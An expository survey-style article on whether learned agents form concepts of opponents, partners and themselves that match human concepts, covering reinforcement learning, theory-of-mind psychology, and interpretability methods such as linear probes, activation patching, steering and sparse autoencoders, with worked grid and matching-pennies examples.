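# What concepts learned agents form, and how far they match human concepts of other agents and themselves

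## Agents, representations and what it means to have a concept

A learned agent is a computer system that receives observations and chooses actions in a way it learned through training, rather than by following rules a programmer wrote. Examples include programs that play board games and video games, simulated robots, and language models that carry out tasks in a software environment. Most run on neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers. Developers choose the training procedure, which sets these numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that people therefore specify how such models learn, but not what they learn.

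An agent that has played a million games against opponents may have no internal representation of an opponent. If it does have one, that representation may not resemble what a person means by "opponent". The same is true of its representations of a partner, a goal or itself. To find out whether an agent has these concepts and whether they match ours, we need a definition of "concept" that an agent could fail to meet and some account of what the human concepts contain.

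### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning is training by reward, and it runs in a loop. At each time step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The environment changes in response and returns a reward $r_t$, which is a single number.

For example, an agent might move around a ten-by-ten grid. Food appears on random squares and is worth 1 point. A rival moves twice as fast as the agent, and the agent loses 10 points if the rival catches it. The agent's observation is a picture of the grid, and its actions are moving in one of the four directions and standing still. Nobody tells the agent which move would have been best. Its only feedback is the change in points, which often comes many steps after the move that led to it.

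The agent's policy, usually written $\pi$, is the learned rule that turns what it has observed into actions. Training looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run, typically with later rewards counting a little less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. Many agents also learn a value estimate, which is a guess at $G_t$ from the current situation. Reward measures how well things are going now, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts the contrast, and value measures how well they will go in the long run. A square next to food pays nothing yet but has a high value. The same square with the rival two steps away has a low one. An accurate value estimate on this grid has to vary with the rival's position, even though nobody has labelled anything in the picture as a rival.

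Some agents also learn a model of the environment, which predicts what will happen next if the agent takes a given action. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes model-based methods, which build such a model and use it to improve the policy, from model-free methods, which learn directly from interaction. According to *A Crash Course on Reinforcement Learning* (2021), "model-free" means only that the method builds no model of the environment's dynamics. A model-free network could still form predictions about the rival if they help it choose moves. A model-based agent might predict the next picture square by square without treating the rival as one thing.

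Memory makes a further difference. The early survey *Reinforcement Learning* starts from the assumption that the agent perceives the exact state of its environment, and drops the assumption only later. On the open grid it holds. Add walls, let the agent see only the squares near it, and it breaks: once the rival has gone behind a wall, the picture looks the same whether the rival is waiting there or has left. An agent without memory chooses from the current observation alone, $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$, so it has to treat the two cases alike. A recurrent network instead carries numbers forward from step to step,

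$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and chooses its action from $h_t$, the hidden state. Anything such an agent retains about a rival it can no longer see has to be in those numbers.

### How a representation forms without a designer

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The units' outputs are the network's activations. After training, the weights stay the same, but the activations change with every observation. A representation is a pattern in the activations that varies with some feature of the world or of the agent.

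Suppose that early in training a few weights happen to make "step left" slightly more likely when the rival's pixels lie to the right. Games in which that happens end in capture a little less often. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions more probable when they led to more reward than expected, so it strengthens the link. After many thousands of games, the network contains a pattern that varies with the rival's direction. This pattern formed because it helped the agent get more reward, without anyone designing a rival detector.

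*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this process conceptual engineering by the network itself. In its example, a network trained only to classify images developed internal patterns for windows, wheels and car bodies, which are useful for recognizing cars. Early machine learning researchers usually had to choose such features by hand.

This account predicts that the agent will form some useful representation, but not that a single unit will stand for "rival". Barez and colleagues describe how a single unit often responds strongly to several things that a person would consider unrelated, so the pattern for any one feature usually spreads over many units. Training also favours whatever earns reward in the training games. If the rival is the only red object on the grid, tracking "red" earns the same reward as tracking "rival".

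### Language-model agents start from human text

Developers build a language-model agent differently. They first train a network to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of human-written text. Then they adjust it by reward, which may come from human ratings of its answers or from automatic checks that it completed a task. Finally, they place it in a loop where its observations (such as a game's description of the board or a program's output) and its actions are both text. Its memory is mostly the written record of what has happened so far, which it processes again as it produces each new piece of output.

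Human writing is full of people who want things, are mistaken about things and deceive each other. Representing these wants and mistakes can help a network predict such writing, even before it has received any reward. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument. It treats text as the product of hidden variables $z_1, \dots, z_\ell$, each standing for something a person could name, such as tense, sentiment or topic. From that assumption, it derives that the activations of a network trained to predict the next word will be approximately a weighted sum of the terms $\log p(z_i \mid x)$. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that a hidden variable takes a particular value, given the text $x$ so far.

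The derivation assumes human-interpretable variables from the start, so it can't establish that a network's concepts are human ones. It does explain how training on text prediction could produce human concepts. Later training by reward might strengthen, redirect or leave alone what the network learned from prediction. The difference in origin also affects how to interpret a match with human concepts. If the grid agent, which was trained without text, turned out to have something like our concept of a rival, the concept would have come from its task, whereas a language model may simply have learned it from human writing.

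### Decodable, used, human-like

Philosophers dispute what kind of thing a concept is, but Margolis and Laurence (2023), in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Concepts*, take it as relatively uncontroversial that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts and are crucial to categorising, inferring, remembering, learning and deciding. Barez and colleagues use a looser notion of a concept, as a distinct and reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts. They allow that people may have no name for such a unit, and say that researchers have so far done little to identify these alien concepts. A unit of information could meet that definition without affecting anything the agent does, so for agents it is more useful to define a concept more strictly, as a representation that tracks one distinction across varied situations and affects what the agent does.

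The effect matters because a system can carry information without using it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four properties that people conflate when they talk about representations. An internal state can carry information about something, the information can be useful for the system's goals, it can be in a usable format, and the system can actually use it. A state can have some of these properties without the others. For example, the signal leaving the retina contains enough information to identify an object, but that information becomes easy to read only after a great deal of further processing. A system can also contain useful information in a convenient format and never use it.

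A supposed concept in an agent is decodable if a simple readout can recover the information from the activations, and used if the agent acts on it. It is human-like only if it sorts cases, including unfamiliar ones, as people's concept does. To test whether a concept is decodable, researchers usually use a linear probe, which is a linear model trained to predict a chosen feature from the activations. To test whether it is used, they usually perform an intervention, editing the activations to see whether behaviour changes.

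In the grid example, the agent could nearly always escape its faster rival without using the rival's position. This could happen if the rival entered from the left in every training game and the agent merely learned to stay on the right-hand side. A probe would still easily recover the rival's position from the activations, since the position was in the picture. But if the activations were edited to indicate a rival on the right, the agent would stay where it is.

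Now suppose the edit does work, and the agent moves away from a rival that isn't there, which shows that it uses the representation. Suppose also that the agent walks into a blue rival just as fast as the red one, and flees from a red rock. Then the representation is of red things, and it matched the human concept perfectly as long as the rival was the only red thing. A human-like concept would cover the blue rival and exclude the rock, and it probably wouldn't make the agent flee from a red rival too slow to catch it.

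The agent may have misrepresented the rock as a rival, or correctly represented something red. Baker and colleagues argue that information alone can't settle such a case, because the agent's internal state carries information about both, so we also have to consider what the state is for. Philosophers disagree about whether representation requires the possibility of error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes it a condition, alongside information and use. *Representation in large language models* (2025), discussing a similar set of criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, leaves misrepresentation off its own list because it explains nothing by itself. It also objects to tying each representation to a single task, because claims about what a system represents then lose much of their generality. Whichever definition is right, an agent's errors, such as fleeing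 red rocks and ignoring blue rivals, are very good evidence of which distinction it tracks.

### What people take another agent to be

Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others and to predict behaviour from them. It involves several skills. *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children* (Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues, 2020) found 220 measures for children under six, covering intentions, desires, emotions, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs and non-literal speech. Four components matter most for comparison with learned agents.

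Infants attribute goals to other agents early in life. In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) summarise what infants expect of other agents, much of it in place by the end of the first year. Infants expect someone who keeps reaching for a ball to want the ball, not the place where it has been. They treat fetching a tool as a means to another goal. They also expect an agent to move efficiently towards its goal, unless it has moved inefficiently from the start.

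Beliefs are harder, because a belief can be false. In the Sally and Ann task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Ann moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it. A child who says the basket has separated Sally's belief from the facts. If nobody had moved the marble, the child could have answered correctly from the marble's location alone, without considering Sally. Children typically pass between the ages of three and five. Beaudoin and colleagues report claims that children have some understanding of false beliefs at fifteen months, along with failures to replicate such results.

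Abilities enter through cost. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people, from infancy on, assume that others choose the plan $p$ with the highest expected utility,

$$U(p) = R(p) - C(p),$$

where $R$ is the reward the person expects and $C$ the cost. Observers then reason backwards from the choice to the rewards and costs that would best explain it. Costs differ between people, so the same choice can reveal different things. If someone who much prefers crackers takes the cookies from a low shelf and leaves the crackers on a high one, perhaps they can't climb. Because the calculation uses expected rewards and costs, it also leaves room for ignorance: a person who reaches for a fruit and then says "yuck" had probably never tasted it. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that this is an account of how people think others act. People often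 act otherwise. An artificial agent could predict its opponents better than any human player and still have a less human-like concept of them.

The remaining component is persistence. People treat others as the same individuals over time, each with their own preferences and knowledge. Gandhi and colleagues note that infants who have learned what one person likes form no expectation about what a newcomer likes. In adults, this develops into what *At the heart of human communication* calls folk psychology, an understanding of how lasting traits and personal histories influence behaviour.

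### What people take themselves to be

*The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* (Jahanian Najafabadi, Longo and Liepelt, 2026) adopts the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's distinction between a minimal self and a narrative self. The minimal self exists in the present moment and includes the senses of ownership (this body is mine) and agency (I am controlling this movement). Both senses grow stronger when feedback from a movement matches what the brain predicted. The narrative self extends over years and consists of the stories people construct about their lives. *Development of Embodied Sense of Self Scale (ESSS)* links the two selves through memory: "I am doing this" becomes "I did that", which then helps determine "I will do that".

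Two further components come from theory of mind, which covers one's own mind as well as other people's. They are knowledge of what one does and doesn't know, and an estimate of what one can do and at what cost. In Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' account, an agent has to estimate its own costs and rewards before it acts, and its estimates may be wrong.

Much of the psychology of the self concerns feelings, but for an artificial agent the three questions cover only whether it has the information and acts on it. Some components of the self also need to be translated for artificial agents. A language-model agent has no obvious body, and the nearest equivalent may be the text and commands it produces, as opposed to those that come from elsewhere. The translation is easier on the grid, where each component has a case in which the human concept and a simpler rule lead to different behaviour.

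| Component | Case on the grid | What the human concept leads one to expect or do |
|---|---|---|
| Another's goals | The food that the rival always heads for moves to a new corner | The rival will go to the food, not to the old corner |
| Another's beliefs | The food moves while a wall blocks the rival's view | The rival will try the old square first |
| Another's abilities | A rival of the usual colour moves at half speed | Keep eating until it comes close |
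| Another's persistence | A rival that never chases goes behind a wall, and a stranger comes out | Trust the familiar rival on its return, but not the stranger |
| Which body is mine | A second square appears in the agent's own colour and ignores its commands | Protect the square that obeys |
| What I can do | The agent's own speed drops by half | Start running sooner |
| What I know | The agent has not seen the rival for twenty steps | Look round the corner before crossing |
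| What persists as me | The agent's square changes colour and place in mid-game | Carry on with the same plan, using what it learned before the change |

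## How researchers test for a concept inside an agent

Researchers can record every activation in a trained agent at every step of as many games as they like. But the activations are a few hundred unlabelled numbers, so researchers can't tell from them alone which, if any, concern the rival. They usually start with something they can already label, such as which side the rival is on, and check whether the activations encode it.

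### Linear probes

The researcher lets the trained agent play, without changing its weights, and saves the activations $h$ at each step along with a label $y$ taken from the simulator. A linear probe is then the best fit of

$$y = Wh + b$$

on some of the games, and its score is how well it predicts the labels in the remaining games. Whole games have to go into one set or the other. Neighbouring moments in a game are nearly identical, so a probe that has fitted one of them will look good on the next. *IRumAI* (2026), which probes a rummy-playing agent for the cards in its opponent's hand, splits its data by game for this reason.

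Suppose the grid agent had only two activations, and the researcher recorded four moments:

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Rival's side | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | right | +1 |
| 4 | 3 | right | +1 |
| 1 | 2 | left | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | left | −1 |

The difference between the two activations separates the two sides, though neither activation does so alone. The fitted probe has $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, so it computes $h_1 - h_2$ and predicts "right" if the result is positive. For activations (5, 4.5) in a new game, the result is 0.5, so the probe predicts "right". If the probe is correct on most new moments, the rival's side is decodable from the activations.

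"Correct on most new moments" can be misleading, though. Imagine 100 test moments, with the rival on the left in 90 of them. A probe with $W = 0$ and $b = -1$ ignores the activations, always answers "left" and is 90% accurate. Compare it with a probe that has picked up real information:

| | Always "left" | Informative probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the rival is on the left (90 moments) | 90 | 76 |
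| Correct when the rival is on the right (10 moments) | 0 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 84% |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

When one category is much more common than the others, a probe can score high accuracy by always predicting that category. Macro F1 corrects for this by scoring each category separately, penalising both missed cases and false alarms, and averaging the scores equally. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used it in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They wanted to predict what the agent would later do on each square, and for many squares the answer was "nothing".

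Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) found a more extreme case in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*. They trained three agents to cover three landmarks between them, then used each agent's activations to predict where the others would end up. In one training run, one agent went to the same landmark in 99% of the successful episodes, so a probe could predict its destination almost perfectly without using any activations. The researchers stopped the agents from settling into fixed roles by shuffling their order in every training episode.

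### What a probe's score has to beat

Even on balanced data, the probe might be doing the work itself. One check is to shuffle the labels and fit the probe again. If the shuffling is completely random, no probe should beat chance on new games, and one that does has probably benefited from a faulty split. This won't detect a probe that succeeds by memorising, however. Hewitt and Liang designed a harder check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In their control tasks, each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever the word appears. The grid equivalent would be to assign each of the hundred squares a random colour and ask the probe for the colour of the rival's square. The colours are arbitrary, so the probe has to learn them square by square. The result is a measure called selectivity:

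$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}.$$

High selectivity suggests that a probe's success comes from the activations. Barez and colleagues note that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the success comes from them. Belinkov (2021) writes in *Probing Classifiers* that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more complex probes low selectivity, which is a good reason to use linear ones.

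But selectivity depends on the network's activations as well as the probe. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced a trained language network with a random one, accuracy on the control labels dropped substantially, so the trained activations had been helping with the arbitrary task too. An agent that represents every square distinctly could therefore get a low selectivity score because its representation is good.

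A simpler baseline replaces the activations with random numbers and keeps the true labels, so its score reflects only label frequencies. In the landmark experiment, where the roles were balanced, this score was close to the 33% expected from guessing among three landmarks.

A more demanding baseline is the same kind of probe trained directly on the raw observation. A rival's position may be decodable from the network only because it was in the observation, and a sufficiently complex probe can recover anything computable from the input. Matiisen and colleagues' probes predicted another agent's final landmark with 50–70% accuracy from the first hidden layer and less accurately from the observation, so the network had computed something that made the answer easier to decode. *IRumAI* instead compared its probe with a card counter that spreads probability evenly over every card whose location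 is unknown. The probe's 13 most confident guesses captured 9.9 percentage points more of the opponent's hand. However, the card counter doesn't account for which cards the opponent chose to pick up, so the probe's advantage could still come from a simple readout of the record of play.

For an agent with memory, there is another possibility. Its activations may carry information about the past that is missing from the current observation, even if training contributed nothing. Take two recurrent units with arbitrary weights, which both start at zero and receive a signal $o_t$ that is 1 when the rival is visible and 0 when it isn't. One unit keeps half of its previous value at each step, and the other keeps nine tenths. After two steps, their activations are

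$$h_1 = o_2 + 0.5\,o_1, \qquad h_2 = o_2 + 0.9\,o_1,$$

and therefore

$$o_1 = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{0.4}.$$

A linear probe can recover whether the rival was visible a step ago, although nobody trained either unit to remember it. With hundreds of units that mix and fade their inputs in different ways, a probe can recover much more of the past. Engineers use this in reservoir computing, which *Deep Randomized Neural Networks* (2020) describes as leaving the recurrent weights random and training only the readout. The way the units are connected affects how far back the readout can recover inputs. *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) tried to recover the first input from the activations of untrained networks at step 100, and units connected in a chain did better than the alternative design.

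To measure what training added, researchers also probe an untrained network with the same architecture, fed the same observations, and compare the two scores. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, probed three speech-processing networks for the sounds in short slices of speech. For one of them, the probe scored only slightly higher on the trained version than on the untrained one. A researcher who had probed only the trained version would have wrongly credited training with most of that score.

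A probe that beats all of these baselines still doesn't show that the agent uses the information. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it didn't help with the task, but a probe could still recover it from the trained network. When a linear probe fails to find a property, *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, the result shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the layer tested.

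### Changing the activations

Activation patching is an intervention that copies activations from one run of the agent into another. Let run A have the rival on the right, and run B be the same situation with the rival on the left. The researcher runs B but replaces its activations at some layer with those from A,

$$h^{B} \leftarrow h^{A},$$

and lets the rest of the network continue. If $m$ measures behaviour, such as the probability of stepping left, the usual summary is the fraction of the difference that the patch restores:

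$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_B}{m_A - m_B}.$$

If the agent steps left with probability 0.9 in run A, 0.1 in run B and 0.7 in the patched run, the patch has recovered 75% of the difference. Something in the copied activations is enough to produce most of the change. That something is the rival's side only if nothing else differed between runs A and B, so the choice of pairs matters a lot.

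Removal tests whether the agent needs the information. If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

In the two-activation example, this turns both (2, 1) and (1, 2) into (1.5, 1.5). The right and left cases are now identical, so an agent that relied on the difference should get them wrong.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a case where removing a probe's direction doesn't remove the fact the probe reads. A network stores the same yes-or-no fact twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read the fact from the second copy without any loss. The network's behaviour collapses if the rest of the network used the first copy, and stays the same if it used the second. In neither case has the experimenter found out how the network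 would behave without the fact.

Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string of binary digits has so far contained an odd number of ones. When Jiang removed a single direction, a refitted probe almost always recovered its original accuracy. Jiang then removed one direction after another, refitting the probe each time, until no linear probe beat chance or a preset limit was reached. On two of the tasks, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when a single direction was removed, which could be mistaken for evidence that they didn't use the information. When the larger set was removed, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, compared with at most 4% for random sets of the same size.

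These weren't game-playing agents, and an erased quantity can survive in a form that no linear probe detects. But in general, a removal experiment that leaves behaviour unchanged shows very little until someone has refitted the probe. The comparison with random directions matters just as much, because removing many dimensions can damage the layer enough to cause a large drop in accuracy. On a third task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, Jiang had to remove 100 of a layer's 128 dimensions, and the networks lost between 31% and 64% of their accuracy above chance when 100 random ones were removed instead.

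Steering pushes the activations along a direction instead of deleting it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $v$ is often the average activation with the rival on the right minus the average with the rival on the left. In the example, these averages are (3, 2) and (2, 3), so $v = (1, -1)$. Adding $v$ to the left-hand case (1, 2) gives (2, 1), which is what the network computed for a rival on the right. As a control, the researcher adds a random vector of the same length. For example, adding (1, 1) to the same left-hand case gives (2, 3), which the probe still classifies as "left", so the agent's behaviour shouldn't change in the way the researcher predicted.

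Even with a good control, a successful steering experiment doesn't show whether the direction represents a situation or the action the agent usually takes in it. For example, an agent with a rival on its right usually steps left, so the direction might stand for "rival on the right" or only for "step left". Researchers can tell these apart by placing a wall on the agent's left. If the edit changes where the agent represents the rival, the agent should escape up or down. If the edit only triggers a movement, the agent will walk into the wall.

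### Looking for features without labels

Probes and the interventions built on them can find only what somebody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders are the main attempt to get round this. They assume that a network packs many more features than it has activations into overlapping directions, with only a few features active at a time. The autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to rebuild each activation vector from a short list of directions:

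$$h \approx \hat{h} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The $d_j$ are the learned directions, and each $z_j$ is the amount of direction $j$ present at that moment. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the $z_j$ at zero. A researcher then collects the moments when a given $z_j$ is high and looks for what they have in common. If $z_j$ is high whenever a fast-moving object approaches, whatever its colour, the agent may have a concept of threat that nobody had thought to probe for.

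An autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activations well without finding the network's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. In their more realistic setting, four leading designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were the most frequent ones, so an autoencoder may miss a concept that the network rarely uses.

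The same researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models, but kept crucial parts of the autoencoders frozen at or near random values. On a standard test of whether features are interpretable, these autoencoders scored 0.87 and properly trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of whether editing a feature changes the model's output in a targeted way, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues list further criticisms from 2025, including that the features depend heavily on the autoencoder's settings and random starting point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. A feature with a plausible name is therefore a hypothesis, and it needs the same baselines and interventions as a feature found with a probe, although these results don't show that trained networks lack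 such features.

### Behavioural tests and the shortcut objection

Researchers have borrowed heavily from psychology to test whether a concept is human-like. The simplest test pairs an agent with novel partners. Matiisen and colleagues paired agents trained without the shuffling with two scripted partners that each went straight to a fixed landmark, leaving one free. An agent that inferred its partners' goals would go to the free landmark. In the run they describe in detail, the agent with the strongest preference for one landmark covered the free one in 78% of episodes when it was the agent's favourite, but in at most 5% when it was either of the others. The agent's good results with familiar partners had come largely from a fixed division of labour.

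*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates false belief with a locked door that another agent believes is unlocked. An observer with the human concept of false belief would expect that agent to try the door. We can't tell from the paper's own agents whether such a concept forms by itself, because the researchers trained part of the network to output beliefs, using the correct answers as labels.

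Mirror tests are meant to detect a self-concept. The experimenter marks an animal's body where the animal can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether it touches its own body or the reflection. A simulated agent rewarded for touching marks in front of one fixed mirror could pass without a self-concept by learning which movement goes with each reflected position. Moving the mirror would expose this, because the learned movements would no longer match the reflected positions.

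Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, raise this kind of objection to research on theory of mind in learned agents in general. An agent that can earn the same reward with a simpler rule may learn that rule, just as the grid agent might track "red" instead of the rival. They call such rules shortcuts, a term they take from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Children don't acquire theory of mind by practising the Sally and Ann task, so passing it reflects an ability they developed elsewhere. An agent trained on such a task may have learned only how to do that task.

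Aru and colleagues' main example comes from work that some of them did themselves. A subordinate agent learned to take food when a dominant agent couldn't see it, and to leave it alone otherwise. In a fixed environment, the positions of the two agents and the food, and the direction the dominant agent is facing, are enough to determine the right choice, so the subordinate could behave as if it were taking the other's perspective without doing so. They also find possible shortcuts in many other tasks. In repeated games, an agent can do well by copying its opponent's last move, and in the landmark task, it can rely on the starting positions. They say that the agents could have used these rules, but that no one has shown they did.

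Researchers can answer the objection by testing cases where the rule and the concept predict different behavior. For example, they can put an opaque wall between the dominant agent and the food. The dominant agent is still near and facing the right way, so an agent following the geometric rule should stay away, but an agent that represents what the other can see should take the food. For written tests, *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) has a language model propose shortcuts for each set of questions, such as picking the first person mentioned or going by the length of the answer options. It also checks whether particular words give the answers away. The Sally and Ann task needs a version in which Sally watches the marble move, because otherwise naming the first container is always correct.

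A critic can always propose a more complicated rule that also covers the wall, but I think this objection gets weaker as the tests accumulate, because a rule that handles walls, darkness, closed eyes and unfamiliar agents does much of what we mean by representing what another can see. Shortcuts are also not always a sign of a non-human mind. Aru and colleagues note that human adults use them too when busy with something else, and that researchers still argue over whether chimpanzees and infants pass similar tests by using simple cues.

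Researchers can also change the training so that the shortcut no longer helps. The shuffled agents in the landmark experiment did about equally well with familiar and scripted partners. Aru and colleagues favour going further, using open-ended environments with many different tasks, though they doubt that variety alone would be enough.

They also recommend probing the network for the other agent's mental state, removing the part that seems responsible, and checking whether the agent can still do the task. If it can, they say, it was probably using a shortcut, or else that part wasn't needed. Jiang's results add a third possibility, that the removal left a usable copy behind. The combined test is still the best one available, provided the researcher refits the probe after the removal and includes cases the shortcut gets wrong.

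| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on new games | A simple readout can recover the information | Whether it was already easy to read from the input or an untrained network |
| Linear probe that also beats the baselines | Training made the information easier to read | Whether the agent uses it |
| Activation patching | The copied activations are enough to change behaviour | Which difference between the two runs was responsible |
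| Removal, with a refitted probe and random controls | The agent needs the removed directions | Whether they matter for this information or for something that overlaps with it |
| Steering, with a random-direction control | This particular direction influences behaviour | Whether it stands for a situation or only for an action |
| Sparse autoencoder | Some learned direction is active in moments that a person can describe | Whether it is one of the network's own features, and whether the agent uses it |
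| Behavioural test on unfamiliar cases | The agent isn't relying on the shortcut that the test excludes | Whether it uses another shortcut, and what it represents internally |

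## How observations, memory and reward decide what an agent represents

A ten-by-ten grid with one agent, one rival and one piece of food has a million possible arrangements. An agent that learned a separate response to each would need an enormous amount of play, so in practice it has to respond alike to many arrangements that differ in detail. Some of these groupings cost it points and others don't. That cost is the only thing reward can teach it about which groupings to keep. (Whether the agent also represents reward itself is a separate question.)

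### Which situations an agent can merge

Research on state abstraction asks when an agent can treat two states as one without losing any reward. A strict answer is bisimulation. Two states $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar if, for every action $a$, they give the same immediate reward and the same chance of moving into each group $C$ of merged states:

$$r(s,a) = r(t,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid t,a).$$

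A simple procedure finds these groups, even though their definition refers to the groups themselves. It first groups all states that give the same immediate rewards. It then splits any group whose members lead to different groups, and repeats this until nothing more splits. On the grid, a red rival and a blue rival that chase in the same way stay in the same group. A rival that moves at half speed splits off after a few rounds, because it leads to capture less often.

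A coarser rule uses the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$, the long-run reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. It merges two states if $Q^*(s,a) = Q^*(t,a)$ for every action. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. In one state, every move earns 0.9 points at once and ends the game. In another, every move earns nothing now and 1 point on the next step. All the action values are 0.9, so this rule merges the states, but bisimulation keeps them apart. An agent that merged them would still choose well, but it couldn't predict when its points would arrive.

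Both rules identify distinctions that an agent can drop without doing worse, but training won't necessarily remove them. For example, the activations may still encode the rival's colour simply because it was visible in the input image.

An agent that learns a model of its environment can economise in a similar way, by getting right only what affects value. For a value function $v$, a model with rewards $\tilde r$ and transition probabilities $\tilde P$ is value-equivalent to the real environment if, for every state and action,

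$$\tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Suppose the rival turns left or right at random, and the agent's prospects are worth 4 points either way. A model that always predicts "left" is wrong half the time but still gives the right value. If the two outcomes were worth 0 and 10 points, a model could give the right value by predicting a situation worth 5 that never occurs. The full definition requires the values to match for a set of value functions and policies, and a larger set rules out more wrong models. An agent with one narrow task may therefore have a model of its rival that no person would recognise as one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction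 and decisions.

### A worked example: matching pennies

Matching pennies is small enough to work out completely. In each round, the agent and its opponent both choose heads or tails. The agent gets +1 if the choices match and −1 if they don't, and then sees what the opponent chose. Half of the opponents play heads with probability 0.7 and half with probability 0.3. Each opponent keeps the same probability for the whole game, which has no fixed end.

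An agent that always plays heads earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 a round against the heads-lovers and −0.4 against the tails-lovers, so it averages 0. Always playing tails also averages 0, and so does any fixed mixture of the two. An agent that knew its opponent's type would earn 0.4 a round against every opponent.

Nobody tells the agent the type, but the opponent's choices are evidence. A heads-lover is 7/3 times as likely as a tails-lover to produce each heads, and 3/7 times as likely to produce each tails. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the log-odds are therefore

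$$\log \frac{P(\text{heads-lover})}{P(\text{tails-lover})} = (h - t)\log\frac{7}{3} \approx 0.847\,(h - t).$$

| Heads minus tails | Probability of a heads-lover | Expected reward for playing heads |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.34 |

An agent that follows the running majority earns an average of 0.16 in the second round, 0.23 in the fourth, and close to 0.4 after enough rounds.

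The agent only needs to store one number in its hidden state, heads minus tails. The histories "heads" and "heads, tails, heads" both give a difference of 1, so they are bisimilar and the agent can forget which one happened. Differences of 1 and 3 have the same best move now, but the agent has to distinguish them because one more tails would leave it undecided in the first case and still fairly confident in the second.

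Now suppose that all opponents play heads with probability 0.5. Every strategy earns 0, and the counter is useless because a run of heads is no longer evidence about the opponent. A person would see an opponent who chooses on a whim and one who consults a table of random digits as different players, but the agent would earn no more reward by distinguishing them.

In the original game, the counter tracks a distinction and affects what the agent does, but that does not make it a concept of the opponent's preference. If the opponent were replaced with a coin drawn from a bag where half the coins land heads 70% of the time and the other half 30%, the observations and rewards would have exactly the same probabilities, so training would produce the same counter. A probe for "prefers heads" would succeed in both cases, even though nothing in the agent would correspond to the difference between a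 player and a coin.

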